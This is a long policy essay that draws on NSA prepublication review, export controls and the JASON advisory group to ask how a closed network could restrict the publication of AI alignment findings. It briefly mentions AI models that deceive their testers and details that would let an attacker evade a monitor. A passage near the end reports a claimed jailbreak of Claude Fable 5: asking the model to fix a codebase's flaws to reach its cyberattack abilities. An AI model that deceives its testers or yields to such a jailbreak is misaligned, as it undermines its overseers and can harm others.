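Inman first wanted a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one for atomic energy, but found no support for it in Congress or the Carter administration. The Justice Department had also advised that using arms export rules to stop scientists from disclosing their ideas was unconstitutional. Inman could do little but persuade, though he kept warning academics that the NSA might seek legislation if they couldn't reach an agreement.

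In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The scheme they recommended in 1981, as a two-year trial, had five steps:

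1. The NSA consults the professional societies and announces which areas of research it wants to see.
2. Authors in those areas send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as they submit it to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explains them as far as is feasible.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
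5. The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to submit a paper or accept a restriction.

Like any secret reviewer, the NSA often couldn't justify a cut without revealing the secret behind it. The appeal committee was meant to solve this problem, since its members would hold high security clearances and could hear the full reasons. But *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (Landau, 1983) noted that the committee's advice did not bind the NSA. It didn't bind the author either, so in a serious dispute each side could do as it liked.

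Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the scheme. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary arrangement might be a first step to a compulsory one. He thought that withholding results would lower the quality of research, and that the public had more to gain from strong encryption than the NSA had to lose. In his view, the agency should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An NSF advisory panel agreed with much of this and called the proposed review unnecessary and unprecedented.

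A recent case supported their argument about public benefit. In 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain, helped by information from unencrypted telephone calls to the Department of Agriculture. The NSA read foreign messages, so it had reason to want weak ciphers to stay in use. A company reviewing jailbreak research, by contrast, wants to repair its own model, though it may be less keen for its rivals to repair theirs.

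The NSA disliked the scheme for nearly opposite reasons. It worried that a purely voluntary system would set a precedent, and that journals would already be sending manuscripts to outside referees while the agency reviewed them. According to Wallerstein, it most feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through and do serious damage. The agency expected this to become more likely as more researchers entered the field.

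### What the review caught

Early counts of the papers reviewed differ, probably because they are from different dates. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) cites a total of 25 from a congressional hearing in March 1982. Landau gives 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Wallerstein gives about 46 and reports that the NSA saw security problems in only two (about 4%), which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction.

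Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that authors had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA no longer gave exact figures but said that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had not published work because of an NSA request. In August 1989 an NSA spokeswoman told the New York Times that the agency approved about 93% of submissions (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). The article did not break down the rest. If the same rate held for the first 500 papers, the agency would have raised objections to about 35 of them. These figures don't show how many authors in the field submitted nothing.

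Most accounts of the scheme's effect on research are favourable. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, convened an expert panel on encryption policy, which found that the two-year trial was still running after more than a decade (ACM, 1994). The NSA had made few requests, and the panel saw no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reached the same conclusion.

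This evidence is thinner than it looks. The National Research Council's source for the claim is the ACM report, which Landau co-wrote and which relies on her 1988 article for the details of the NSA's requests. Her article describes a much calmer relationship than in the late 1970s, but it adds that some computer scientists found even voluntary submission chilling. Nobody appears to have counted the projects that researchers avoided or the students who chose another subject. Still, academic cryptography grew quickly in these years, so any chilling effect can't have been very large.

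Sources disagree about when the scheme ended. Corrigan-Gibbs reports Inman's recollection that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because uses of cryptography multiplied. But the ACM and the National Research Council described it as still in operation in 1994 and 1996, respectively. Their reports are better evidence on the date, because Inman was speaking decades later and had left the NSA by 1982. He may well be right about the cause, since the scheme could have stayed formally open long after most people in the field had stopped using it.

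The NSA benefited from the scheme even when it asked for nothing. Landau remarked that the submissions gave the agency an easy way to track its competitors' work. Authors benefited too, at least once. In 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for a US patent on a method of proving that you know a secret, such as an access code, without revealing any part of it. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order in January 1987 at the US Army's request. The inventors had already presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States the previous summer, including at an international congress of mathematicians, but the order required them to warn every American who had heard about it and to report every foreigner who had.

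American computer scientists and a New York Times reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. Shamir publicly thanked people at the NSA for their help, but the agency refused to comment. Defence officials explained that the Army's reviewers hadn't known that the work was already public or that the inventors were not American, both of which the NSA's cryptographers knew.

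The review deserves little credit for limiting harm to national security. Inman later said that the damage he had feared was smaller than expected because, for years, hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, argue that the government controlled the spread of encryption much more effectively by restricting product exports. Inman also changed his mind about the goal. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how soon researchers could supply encryption to protect companies as well as the government. By then thieves had stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, and he blamed weak security outside government for losses of that kind.

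### How the Merkle paper got out

In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students on whose behalf Hellman had spoken in 1977. Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, described two fast ciphers and a method of checking that nobody had altered a file. The government's standard cipher suited special hardware, and Merkle estimated that in software it ran five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. Faster software would have made strong encryption available on ordinary computers. The paper also discussed the design of S-boxes, the scrambling tables inside such ciphers. The NSA had restricted publication about the S-boxes in the government standard.

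Merkle gave the paper to several colleagues for comment. Xerox also showed the paper to government officials because the company wanted a licence to export a program. Company executives said NSA officials then told them they would prefer that Xerox not publish the paper. The NSA said it had no record of any review. The paper may therefore never have gone through the Study Group's scheme, so the case is better evidence about informal pressure on authors than about the five steps.

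Xerox decided against publication. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, believed that the NSA had threatened to stop doing business with a division of the company. Xerox's vice president for research insisted that it was a business decision unrelated to pressure from the agency. In either case, Merkle's employer made a choice that the last step of the scheme left to the author and the journal.

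A colleague who had received the paper for comment was troubled by the restriction and passed a copy to Gilmore. On 13 July, Merkle telephoned Gilmore to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. That same day, Gilmore announced in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) that he would sell a printed copy to anyone for $10. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites around the world. By Gilmore's account, Merkle wanted the work released but had not asked him to release it. Merkle then wrote to the sites to say that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

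Gilmore faced no charges because the paper was neither classified nor government-funded. Xerox chose not to sue. Conjecture's policy relied on the threat of dismissal or a ruined reputation to deter leaks, but Gilmore worked for neither Xerox nor the NSA, and many people he respected would have admired him for leaking the paper. Press reports did not name the reviewer who gave it to him.

The attempt to suppress the paper seems to have caused the leak. Gilmore wrote that Xerox had distributed it without conditions for several months before the NSA heard of it. During that time nobody thought it worth sending to thousands of sites. The reviewer acted out of concern about the restriction, and Gilmore told the New York Times that he wanted to make a point about suppressing valuable information. A network that restricts a finding after drafts have circulated would face the same risk, because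 some people with copies never agreed to keep it secret.

### Would the same review work for alignment findings?

Wallerstein thought the scheme depended on three unusual features of cryptography, and he doubted that other sciences shared them. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself. And papers that would interfere with its work were rare.

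Alignment research is already too big to meet the condition on size. At least several hundred people work on it, in companies, universities and nonprofits in many countries. The NSA's reviewers received roughly 70 papers a year on average up to 1988. For illustration, if a reviewer of alignment papers received 1,000 a year and objected to between 4% and 7% of them, it would have 40 to 70 disputes to settle every year. Reaching informal agreement with 70 authors who don't know the reviewers personally is much harder than reaching it with two who do.

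Review would also delay many alignment findings, because researchers post them on blogs or forums as soon as they finish writing. The NSA could examine a cryptography paper without delaying it, because journals take months to process one. Even in cryptography, review of the paper often came too late. Hellman thought that researchers kept from publishing would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication", and Shamir's team had done something close to that before the Army read their patent application.

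No single organisation could easily take the NSA's place as reviewer. The Army's mistake in 1987 shows what can go wrong when the reviewer doesn't follow the field. The people best able to recognise a dangerous alignment finding probably work at the leading AI companies, but a company could use early access to outsiders' papers for its own models, or object to a paper because it was embarrassing. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI have less commercial interest but also know less about what the companies have already discovered privately. A reviewer needs that knowledge to tell whether a paper gives rivals anything new, but may then be unable to explain an objection, just as the NSA could not tell Hellman which subjects to avoid.

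How many papers would be a problem depends on the rule for closing them. A narrow rule might cover working attacks on released models and the details that would let a model or an attacker evade a particular monitor. It would probably catch a small share of papers, and authors could often solve the problem by cutting a few paragraphs or waiting for a fix. A rule against anything that might improve capabilities would catch far more, perhaps including most work on scalable oversight. Davida's objection about basic and applied research would then come up for almost every submission.

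Even under a narrow rule, breakthrough papers would remain a problem, because researchers who make a breakthrough have the most to gain from publishing it. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers in this position are not neutral judges of their own work. Hellman came to agree. He regretted that in the heat of the dispute with the NSA he had stopped asking what was right because he expected never again to have so much influence on society.

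## Did export controls keep scientific knowledge from spreading?

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods abroad, and in the United States they also cover knowledge about those goods. In the early 1980s officials used them to keep papers off conference programmes and foreigners out of the audience. This disrupted some meetings, but there is little evidence that it kept much science from the Soviet Union. Since 1985 the government has mostly not restricted unclassified university research if the researchers are free to publish it. Members of a closed network agree not to publish, so they could lose that protection.

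### How shipping rules cover a conversation

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on a Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods such as advanced computer chips. Both also cover information about how to make or use the listed items, because a country with the design for a missile part can make the part itself. This information is called "technical data" in ITAR and "technology" in the EAR. A blueprint, an email or a spoken explanation can therefore need a licence.

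Telling a foreign national about controlled technology inside the United States is a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor in Boston who explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese doctoral student has, in legal terms, exported it to China. The rule doesn't apply to students who are US citizens or permanent residents. ITAR is stricter and counts every citizenship a foreign person has ever held.

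US officials have also applied export controls to talks at open meetings inside the country, on the grounds that foreigners could be listening, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Joseph Meyer relied on the same idea in his 1977 letter to the engineers' institute. In 2012 the Dutch government made a virologist get an export licence before he could send an influenza paper to a journal.

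### The dispute over open meetings

In February 1980 the Commerce Department told the organisers of a small meeting on magnetic bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that the talks could count as exports. The organisers withdrew their invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. Other foreigners had to promise in writing not to pass on what they heard. Within the decade, hard disks and memory chips had made bubble memory obsolete.

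Two years later Bobby Inman, who had moved from the NSA to the CIA, suggested in a speech that scientists in other fields accept the kind of review cryptographers had agreed to. Corson recalled that the speech, given to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in January 1982, set off widespread discussion of how to balance science and security.

The largest intervention came that August, days before the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) opened an international symposium in San Diego with about 600 papers. The Defense Department objected that many of the papers contained technical data that nobody had cleared for a foreign audience, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them. None of the withdrawn papers was classified, but the military had funded much of the work, so the authors had good reason not to argue.

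By 1985 the department had found a compromise that resembled a closed network. At another SPIE meeting, it allowed some papers to be presented only in sessions that excluded most foreigners, and attendees had to sign a form accepting the export rules. Several scientific societies responded that they would not sponsor restricted sessions.

The National Academies had meanwhile appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to study the conflict. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), weighed three competing national interests: limiting Soviet military gains from American research, keeping American technology and the economy advancing, and protecting the values of education. The panel received classified briefings on what the Soviet Union had acquired. It accepted that the losses were serious but concluded that universities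 and open scientific communication accounted for very little of them. Espionage and equipment purchases, legal and illegal, accounted for much more.

That is the best evidence available on whether controls on scientific communication were worth having, but the panel depended on what the intelligence agencies chose to show it, and the academies had an interest in open science. Its conclusion fits the history of cryptography, where restricting products slowed the spread of encryption more than reviewing papers did. The panel also saw the problem growing. According to the National Academies, companies were funding more and more dual-use research for purely civilian purposes, and in some of those fields the government no longer had a monopoly on new knowledge. Classification and research contracts, its usual means of preventing leaks, might no longer be enough. AI is an extreme case of this,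 since private companies do most of the leading work.

### Would an alignment finding meet the Corson criteria?

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
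3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes a model follow instructions much more reliably and halves the cost of training. The method easily meets the speed criterion because the company can use it in its next training run. It probably also meets the applications criterion because it is a dual-use production technique.

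The benefit to an adversary is less certain. With the Soviet Union gone, the natural substitute is a rival state with its own AI developers. A method that halved their training costs might bring a significant military benefit, if they could apply it and had the chips to exploit it, but a small improvement in their models' honesty would not. The criterion also does not cover careless developers at home, who were the main worry for MIRI and Conjecture. A former consultant to the panel recalled, in remarks published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that the panel had foreseen a need for different restrictions once the main threats were no longer Soviet. It had not worked out what those restrictions should be.

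The criterion on sources would be the hardest for the method to meet. The method qualifies only while American researchers alone have it, or everyone else who has it guards it equally well. Researchers in many countries work on training methods and publish them, and the company can't easily tell whether one of them has already found this one. If a foreign team posts the method online, there is no longer a case for restricting it.

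Most other alignment findings would fail the criteria sooner. A jailbreak for a public model can have immediate harmful uses, but anyone with an internet connection can look for it, so it could also come from outside the United States. Evidence that a model deceives its testers usually has no military application. The criteria would therefore justify restricting only a few findings, and only for a limited time.

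Even for technologies that met all four criteria, the panel preferred mild measures. It advised considering classification if government-supported research would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time, but noted that most universities refuse classified work. Otherwise, the government could bar nationals of particular countries from a project it funded, and could ask to see manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal. The government would then have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

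### What the exemption protects

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work where national security requires control. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* likewise describes classification as the means of controlling fundamental research, and a mix of classification and export rules as the means of controlling advanced technology.

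The directive counts both basic and applied research as "fundamental" if scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. It excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design, whose results people ordinarily keep private. Whether work qualifies therefore depends largely on what the researchers intend to do with it, so the same experiment could be fundamental research for a group that plans to publish and not for one that doesn't.

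The directive guides federal agencies and leaves existing statutes in force. The protection that matters to most researchers is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which do not apply to technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research does not qualify as fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Even if a network's wish to prevent accidents counts as neither reason, the EAR can still apply to findings its members have promised to keep secret, because the members do not intend to publish them.

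Authors keep the exemption if a company sponsoring their research checks the paper for its own trade secrets or briefly delays it to apply for a patent. A result that has lost the exemption can also regain it once all restrictions on publishing it have ended. A network with short embargoes would therefore cause its academic members fewer legal problems than one with permanent secrecy, though the results would not be exempt during the embargo.

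### A university group joins a closed network

Suppose a professor at an American university has three doctoral students: an American, an Indian citizen who is a permanent US resident, and a Chinese citizen on a student visa. They work with a researcher in London on detecting deception in language models. The group publishes all its results, so everyone can discuss them freely before publication.

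The group then joins a closed network and signs an agreement not to publish any finding above the lowest tier without the network's permission. Its later results in the higher tiers lose the exemption. Findings it receives from companies probably never had it, because the exemption covers the results of fundamental research but not controlled technology supplied for use in that research.

If the group loses the exemption, the rules apply, but it may not need a licence. The next step is to check whether the technology is on a control list. If no entry covers a method for detecting deception, the professor can normally still explain it to everyone in the group. A finding that includes working attack software needs more care, because the Commerce list has entries for cyber-intrusion tools.

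If the government later places the method under export controls, the American and the Indian student can continue, since neither is a foreign person under the rules. The professor would need a licence to tell the Chinese student anything controlled about the method, and possibly another to send it to London. Without the first licence, the Chinese student could not attend some group meetings or open some shared folders, and might be unable to finish a thesis. Many universities refuse research with restrictions of this kind. Export rules could therefore bar people from seeing a finding because of their nationality, even if the network had vetted and cleared them, and the network would lose their criticism.

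Breaking export control rules can lead to prison. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled technical data and took project material to China, though the university's export control officer had warned him about the rules. A jury convicted him in 2008, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and he lost his appeal in 2011. The case came under ITAR and concerned a weapons contract, so it is a poor guide to how an alignment researcher would be treated. But it shows that prosecutors will treat a professor's sharing of controlled data with his own foreign students as an export.

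### When publication itself is the export

Researchers who want to publish have stronger protection, because the First Amendment limits the US government's power to stop speech in advance. Daniel Bernstein tested that limit as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter, and he sued in 1995.

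In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 two of three judges on an appeals court agreed. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a decision and no prompt review by a court. But the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

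By then the controls had become hard to defend, because anyone willing to do some tedious work could get round them. The State Department had allowed exports of a printed book containing encryption source code but refused a licence for a disk with the same code on it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning thousands of pages of printed source code, which its publishers could legally export on paper.

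Even a court order may not stop publication for long. In 1979 a court used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used public sources. The court lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information, as the National Research Council recounts.

This offers little legal help to members of a closed network, because Bernstein sought the right to publish openly, while a network shares information privately with chosen people, which is much closer to what export law was written to regulate. In 1978 the same appeals court had accepted controls on the know-how that an American company gave a French firm for making missile parts, though it read the law narrowly to protect ordinary scientific exchange.

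### US controls on AI models in 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It put the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the export control list under classification 4E091, unless the weights were already public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule didn't list methods for training or aligning a model.

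The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that nobody had ever enforced the Diffusion Rule.

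The November rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre abroad that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. The government can thus control remote use by regulating the chips themselves, which are easier to count and trace than ideas.

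But between those two dates, the government showed that it could control a model without any published rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

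The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies, according to the legal site Just Security. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" of Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had in effect created a vetted tier of users and chosen its members. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) that the decision also covered Mythos 5.

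An alignment finding reportedly caused all this. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and reach their full cyberattack abilities. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Companies that expect a privately reported weakness to lead to a product being shut down will be slower to share the next one. The Frontier Model Forum had warned about this fear of penalties.

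The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and a bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access. Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers but don't see the weights. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the rules don't count it as a deemed export to give a finished program to a foreigner in the United States, even though an expert might reconstruct its source code.

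A closed network couldn't rely on that argument, because a member who explains to another how a training method works is transferring the information itself. Its better defence is that no entry on the control list specifically covers alignment methods, and since November none covers model weights either. That defence would last only until the government added an entry or sent a letter.

The government also has a newer framework for reviewing AI models, which it had not published by October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says the open questions include which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An American company that wanted to admit Britain's AI Security Institute to a closed network would need to know whether such sharing is allowed before making the institute any promises.

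## How did JASON give university scientists access to secrets?

Most American universities refuse classified work, but their professors can do it as individuals, away from campus. JASON is a group of mostly university scientists with security clearances who spend part of each summer on secret questions for the US government and return to open research in the autumn. It gives secret programmes outside criticism they would otherwise lack, and published accounts describe no leak by a member. But JASON answers separate questions for one government, and that work is easier to keep secret than a research programme shared between companies.

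### Members, sponsors and questions

About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, founded JASON in January 1960 to advise a government alarmed by the Soviet satellite Sputnik. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described a group of 30 to 40 scientists who met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies, called sponsors, sent them questions. JASON accepted only specific questions that it could answer from scientific principles, and it stayed out of policy. Half to three-quarters of its studies were classified.

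Unlike other advisory groups, JASON has its existing members choose new ones. The Pentagon picks its other science advisers, often from the defence industry, much as AI companies decide which evaluators to let into their offices. JASON's members also stay for a long time. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce became head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, less than the median.

JASON's security contractor has duties that include managing clearances, running a secure facility and tracking classified documents, according to Govly's summary of a Pentagon notice, *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by the government watchdog POGO, reports that JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports.

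Sponsors pay for JASON's reviews because secret research can't go out for ordinary peer review. The small, isolated teams of government scientists who do the research can persuade themselves that a bad idea is sound. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would pack the power of a small nuclear weapon into a hand grenade. The group found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. JASON also concluded that a proposed electric gun could not be made small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon cancelled the project.

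Accounts of these successes come mostly from members and satisfied clients, and JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its advice. Even when a study is released, its effect can be hard to assess. After hearing a senior officer at a party suggest using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, members wrote a secret report in 1967 arguing against it. An official at a defence research institute later said that, as far as he knew, such talk stopped after the report. Freeman Dyson, who co-wrote the report, remembered no official reaction. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, added that he had no evidence that anyone had seriously considered using nuclear weapons in the American war there.

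Members lose research time when they spend their summers on JASON work. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what industry would have paid them for consulting. Some came for only four days a week or skipped a summer, which annoyed the rest because the advice depended on long arguments in person. Members also get no public credit for classified work, so their reputations depend on their open research.

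### The laser guide star

The history of adaptive optics, a technique used in astronomy, shows what JASON members could carry between secret and open work. Air turbulence blurs the view through a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by measuring how the air distorts light from a bright star and bending a mirror to cancel the distortion, hundreds of times a second. Astronomers wanted to use it to observe galaxies, and the military wanted to use it to observe Soviet satellites. But the star has to appear very close to the target, so with natural stars, astronomers could fully correct less than 1% of the sky in visible light.

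In the first half of the 1970s, the Pentagon asked JASON to study adaptive optics, which was then unclassified. Dyson worked out the best possible correction system and published the theory in an optics journal in 1975. The military later classified the field, as he recalled in Web of Stories' *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*.

The next advance was an artificial star. In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for an optics company, wrote a classified proposal to make one by shining a laser into the lower atmosphere, where the air would scatter some of the light back. This spot is only a few kilometres up, so its light passes through different turbulence from the light of a distant star, and the resulting error grows with the size of the telescope. In 1982 a secret JASON report by the physicist Will Happer proposed reducing this error by tuning the laser to a wavelength that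 makes sodium atoms glow in a layer 90 to 100 kilometres up, above almost all the turbulence. The sodium spot could be more than 10,000 times brighter than a spot made by ordinary scattering at the same height.

Artificial stars had an obvious use in astronomy. Some people at the 1982 JASON meeting regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about them, according to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992). Military teams began testing artificial stars in 1983. By February 1989, one team could correct a telescope's view continuously and make stars look about ten times sharper.

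Outsiders had come up with the idea by then. Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published it in France in 1985, with no help from the secret work. Two years later, Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner at the University of Illinois unknowingly began repeating the Pentagon's research. Happer's idea therefore stayed secret for only about three years, though nobody appears to have leaked it. The test results stayed secret for longer. Robert Fugate, who led the Air Force experiments, presented them to nearly 400 astronomers in Seattle in May 1991. In *Revolutionary Imaging*, an Air Force history, Duffner writes that the audience was stunned by how much the military had already done.

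Claire Max, an astronomer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had joined JASON in 1983 and knew both groups. She couldn't tell astronomers what she had learned, so she lobbied generals to release it. While they deliberated, she and her colleagues built a small version with one of Livermore's lasers (*Faust, My Grandfather, & the Laser Guide Star*, The Last Word on Nothing, 2011). After the release, she made adaptive optics her career.

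Dyson and Finkbeiner give her most of the credit, while *Physics Today* emphasises an Air Force adviser who rewrote the classification rules, the end of the Cold War and the cancellation of a laser weapons programme. The accounts agree that people who knew both the classified and the open research pressed for release. Insiders could see from the open literature that astronomers were about to spend public money on work the Pentagon had already paid for.

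Members could thus bring open knowledge into secret work, but could take a secret result out only after the government released it. They could still take away a sense of what was worth trying. Max knew of the military's progress when she built her own system, which probably made the project look less risky. A secrecy agreement can't easily stop a scientist from choosing a promising subject, and rivals may learn from that choice.

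Classification made researchers repeat work and kept astronomers from examining the military's results for most of a decade. Dyson went too far, though, in thinking it had stopped progress both inside and outside the military. He said the military wanted a working system and had no interest in the science, while astronomers saw no point in competing with a budget of billions. But the military teams made rapid technical progress, and a European group began a programme in 1986 that used natural stars, and its system was in regular use on a large telescope in Chile by 1990.

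### Who decides what the public sees

JASON's sponsors can withhold its reports, even unclassified ones. Congress ordered a study of whether ageing plutonium was weakening US nuclear weapons, and JASON finished it in March 2026 for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, requested the unclassified summary under freedom of information law, the agency blacked out all of it. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the group asked whether the agency was suppressing a study that undermined its plans to make new plutonium cores.

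*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency released the two-page summary on 7 August but kept the full report closed. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that the changes observed so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". This weakens the case for rushing to make new cores, but the summary also recommends building the capacity to make them in case problems appear later, so both supporters and opponents of new production could cite it. It contained little that would help an enemy. JASON asked for "rigorous external peer review" of certain statistical analyses before officials relied on them.

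Classifying whole documents can also keep too much secret. Dyson recalled a 1965 Army study of limited wars that combined technical details of weapons with a history of colonial wars. The historians had found that imperial powers usually lost if they spent mainly on fighting and usually won if they spent more on improving civilian life. The Army classified the entire study as secret. Dyson believed the history might have changed US strategy in Vietnam, though nobody can know. The Pentagon was more selective when it later released JASON's own 1967 report, cutting mainly the weights, yields and performance of weapons. A network could similarly put a finding's method in a high tier and its general conclusion in a lower one.

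### Protests and funding crises

The public first learned much about JASON from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971. It revealed that in 1966 JASON scientists had judged the bombing of North Vietnam ineffective and instead recommended an electronic barrier to stop infiltration. The barrier would use sensors to find people and direct attacks on them.

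Protesters then targeted individual members. They forced the cancellation of a lecture by the physicist Murray Gell-Mann in Paris in June 1972 and stopped talks by Sidney Drell in Rome and Corsica. Physics Today reported that the Corsican summer school closed a week early. Demonstrators at Columbia University occupied the physics building for four days and later picketed two members' homes.

Two of the Columbia members defended the group in a newspaper advertisement, saying that members chose their own problems. Their critics replied in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972) that the defence secretary had ordered the barrier study and that officials had briefed the scientists for ten days. The critics had a point, because a sponsor can set the question even when a group chooses its members and reaches its own conclusions. Secrecy also made it harder for the members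 to defend themselves, because they couldn't publish the rest of their work.

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told JASON to admit three people as members. JASON replied that the three didn't meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. DARPA had supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and handled the contracts through which other agencies paid. The office above DARPA soon took over as sponsor.

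That office tried to end its own support in 2019. The Pentagon said closing the contract made "economic sense", though POGO calculated that the department spent $7 million about every six minutes. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that the decision came out when a congressman asked about it at a hearing. The NNSA needed three JASON studies that year, including one on plutonium, so it gave the group a short contract. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The Pentagon still requested no money for the group in the following year's budget, so Congress authorised $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

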